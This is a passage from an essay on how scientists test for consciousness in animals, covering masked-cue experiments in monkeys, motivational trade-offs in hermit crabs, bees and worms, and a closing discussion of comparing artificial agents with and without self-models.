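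When Birch wrote, the evidence from bees was suggestive but incomplete. Honeybees could learn that a smell predicted sugar about five seconds later, but nobody had shown that they learned the length of the gap. In another experiment, bumblebees received sugar, then more sugar 6, 12 or 36 seconds later. They waited longer to stick out their tongues when the interval was longer, so they had some sense of time. Bees also adapt well when the rewarded and unrewarded cues are swapped. Bumblebees that had learned to seek a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred a visible cross. But nobody had tested whether bees lost these abilities when the stimuli were masked.

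Even the full pattern could have another explanation. As with the masked words in simple and complex decisions, the signal might just be too weak for the harder tasks. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that people can do an equally difficult task unconsciously under the same mask.

The human evidence also doesn't separate the two kinds of conditioning as clearly as the method requires. In Lovibond's experiment, awareness accompanied learning whether or not there was a gap. Birch replies that awareness may still help people learn across a gap, even if it also helps with simpler conditioning. That is true, but researchers could then no longer use simpler conditioning as the ability that should survive masking.

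### Looking away from a star

A test in which awareness reverses an animal's response avoids part of this problem. If a signal merely becomes too weak to use, an animal with two choices should guess and be right about half the time. The weak signal alone should not make it wrong more often than right.

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test. The researchers showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to choose the opposite chest. In other trials, a mask replaced the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, and people who did not know about the stars reported no awareness of them. These people chose the correct chest less than half the time. The star apparently drew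 them to the wrong side without their noticing.

The researchers then tested rhesus monkeys, which responded in the same two ways. They learned to choose correctly when the star was visible. With the masked star, they were right only 43.5 percent of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. A result that far from 50 percent would occur by chance about once in 5,500 tries.

In *Animal consciousness*, the psychologist Robert Hampton describes a second task, which measured eye movements. People and monkeys had to look at a target that appeared opposite a star. When the star was on screen for 250 milliseconds, both species learned to look quickly to the other side. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, they did not learn this. The brief star caught their attention and delayed them, so they reached the target more slowly than when stars on both sides gave them no information.

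Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys probably have both unconscious perception and something like human visual awareness. The experiments do show that the monkeys' visual systems responded to the brief stars, since the stars affected the monkeys' behavior. The experiments are also good evidence that monkeys, like people, handle brief and longer cues differently.

Hampton doubts that this tells us much about consciousness. The visual system may need a brief signal to draw attention and a longer one to learn a rule. Ben-Haim and colleagues would need to explain why looking away from a star requires consciousness, when people can learn grammatical patterns and complex movements without it. Hampton also disputes their claim of a double dissociation, a pattern researchers often treat as the best evidence for two separate systems. It requires two manipulations that affect two kinds of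 behaviour in opposite ways, but Ben-Haim and colleagues varied only how long the cue lasted and measured only one kind of behaviour in each task.

I think Hampton is right that the theory is missing, but the experiment is still useful. Monkeys showed the same reversal that goes with a change in reported awareness in humans, which would be a strange coincidence if their vision worked very differently from ours. Monkeys with blindsight had already provided similar evidence. But humans and monkeys inherited much of their visual system from the same ancestors, so they count as one evolutionary case. The same result in an octopus or a bee would be much better evidence of whether this arrangement has evolved repeatedly.

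### Weighing a shock against a shell

Another test concerns feelings. In the 1980s and 1990s, Michel Cabanac and colleagues studied how animals choose between things as different as warmth and food. They argued that pleasure and displeasure provide a common currency, a single scale on which an animal can compare its needs. In one experiment, thirsty rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a drink. The warmer the tunnel and the sweeter the drink, the more they drank. The two effects combined regularly enough that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination of warmth and sweetness.

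Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, define a motivational trade-off as a flexible decision in which an animal balances conflicting motives. Many trade-offs in nature do not meet this definition. For example, some wasps that lay eggs in caterpillars seem to decide when to leave one patch for another by following a fixed rule based on how many caterpillars they have met. Natural selection has adjusted the rule to work well on average, so the wasp does not have to compare the two patches.

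Hermit crabs seem to do more than this. They live in empty shells and prefer some kinds to others. Robert Elwood and a colleague put crabs into shells that could deliver small electric shocks, and slowly raised the voltage. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the crabs first flinched at the same voltage in both kinds of shell, which suggests a reflex. But they left a less preferred shell at a lower voltage than a preferred one. Brown and Birch add that crabs put up with stronger shocks when they could smell a predator, and that for a day after a shock they were more ready to move into another shell.

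Bumblebees made a similar choice between a hot feeder and a cooler one. When both offered equally sweet food, nearly all chose the cooler one, but most chose the hot one when its food was much sweeter. They had to decide where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the food, so they relied on memory. In a follow-up with only ten bees, they chose the same way even when the feeders were empty.

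However, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons, can do something like this. Researchers placed a barrier of harmful copper or concentrated sugar between worms and a smell that usually means food. The worms crossed more often when the smell was stronger and the barrier weaker, and when they had not eaten for a few hours. Earlier encounters with harmful things also affected what they did.

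Brown and Birch think the worm's mechanism is plausibly too simple for conscious experience, but they don't want to abandon the test just because a worm passes it. They argue that the kind of trade-off and the neurons that produce it both matter. In Fitch and colleagues' summary, the worm's trade-offs are relatively inflexible, while the crab takes many features of its situation into account. For instance, a crab deciding whether to fight for a shell considers the shell's size, weight and colour, its own tiredness and how well its opponent is likely to fight.

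Making the requirements stricter is a reasonable way to improve a test, but if researchers do so whenever an unlikely animal meets them, the test will only reflect their opinions about which animals are conscious. To avoid this, they should say in advance which features of a trade-off count and why. The bees' use of memory is a good candidate for such a feature, because it shows that they were comparing options they could not sense at the time.

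Even an elaborate trade-off may not involve feeling. A navigation app compares tolls with minutes saved, presumably without feeling anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* likewise argues that Cabanac's theory can explain how animals choose without showing that every choice involves conscious pleasure. In an earlier commentary, Brown doubted that even humans have a common currency of feeling. Pain may instead capture attention and make it harder to consider anything else, as when someone with a bad toothache tries to compare job offers.

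Brown and Birch also say it is unclear whether anyone has studied how well people make such trade-offs without awareness. For trace conditioning, researchers can compare people who noticed the connection with people who did not. Trade-offs lack even this kind of evidence, partly because psychologists disagree about whether unconscious feelings are possible and have no reliable way to identify them.

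### Tests that start from humans

All these markers depend on humans, the only animals that can tell us what they experience. They also assume something about what consciousness does, which is the measurement problem that Mikhalevich described. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025), Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni warn that signs of consciousness based on human adults can lead us to overestimate or underestimate it in others. An octopus might be conscious in a way that helps it with problems no human has, or it might do unconsciously what we can only do consciously.

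According to *Insect Consciousness*, testing for consciousness through cognitive abilities rather than anatomy also assumes that very different brains can produce it. If consciousness is identical to activity in particular human brain structures, an insect cannot have it, however well it learns.

In defence of the markers, Birch compares a cluster of abilities to the symptoms of a disease. No single symptom proves that a patient has the disease, but several together can make it very likely, even before there is a blood test. Brown and Birch add that the list of markers is always provisional. Researchers can drop a marker that does not occur alongside the others and look for the mechanism behind those that do. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues openly treat the idea that consciousness has a function as a working hypothesis because, they argue, researchers would have no testable predictions without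 it. Birch also replies that the objection that no ability could ever be evidence of consciousness applies equally to research on humans.

These replies are fairly convincing about which animals are conscious, but less helpful in showing whether consciousness is useful. Someone who assumes that consciousness helps with learning, and so concludes that bees are conscious because they learn well, can't then cite bees as evidence for that assumption. *Phenomenal interface theory* likewise notes that even if a list of markers persuades us that insects are conscious, we still won't know how or why.

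The comparisons can still test the assumption, because Birch's hypothesis predicts that certain abilities will disappear together under masking and occur together in lineages that evolved them separately. Finding otherwise would count against the hypothesis. But even if the predictions hold, epiphenomenalists can say that experience merely accompanies a shared brain mechanism. Cross-species evidence could therefore show that a certain kind of processing is useful and has evolved several times, but not whether the experience adds anything.

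We also learn little from these tests about awareness of processes, because they examined whether monkeys were aware of a star, not whether they were aware of how their brains located it. To test whether awareness of a process would have added little to survival, we would need to compare lineages that have the same process but differ in how aware they are of it. Some experiments let animals skip a difficult question in return for a small, certain reward. An animal that skips the questions it would have got wrong can judge how likely it is to be right, but it may know nothing about how it reached its answer, and nobody has a good way to find out whether it does.

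### Artificial agents

Programmers can compare two agents that differ in only one part, which biologists can't do. For example, only one agent might have a self-model (a record of its own condition and how reliable its judgements are), or only one might have a workspace through which its parts share information. If both had the same training and computing power and the agent with the extra part did better, we would know that self-monitoring or sharing information helped with that task. We could also make self-monitoring use up some of the agent's resources and directly test when it stopped being worthwhile. But the answer would depend on the amount we chose, and we don't know how much self-monitoring used in our ancestors. These experiments also wouldn't tell us whether either agent experienced anything.

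Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines could meet all our cognitive requirements without what they call experiential awareness, the ability to tell the present from the past and from imagined futures, and to place oneself in it. They say that mammals imagine danger with some of the same circuits that perceive it, and that these circuits can set off automatic reactions such as fear or flinching. An animal that could not tell imagined predators from real ones might therefore flee from a predator it had only imagined while planning. Engineers can build machines without these reactions, so the machines would not need the same safeguard. This is a formal argument, not an experiment, and it is not entirely convincing, because a robot that plans ahead also has to keep track of which situation it is actually in.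 By their definition, that may already be a simple form of experiential awareness. Even if they are right about machines, they have shown only that planning without experiential awareness is possible, not that it evolved in any animal. They think mammals needed experiential awareness because of the reactions they had inherited.
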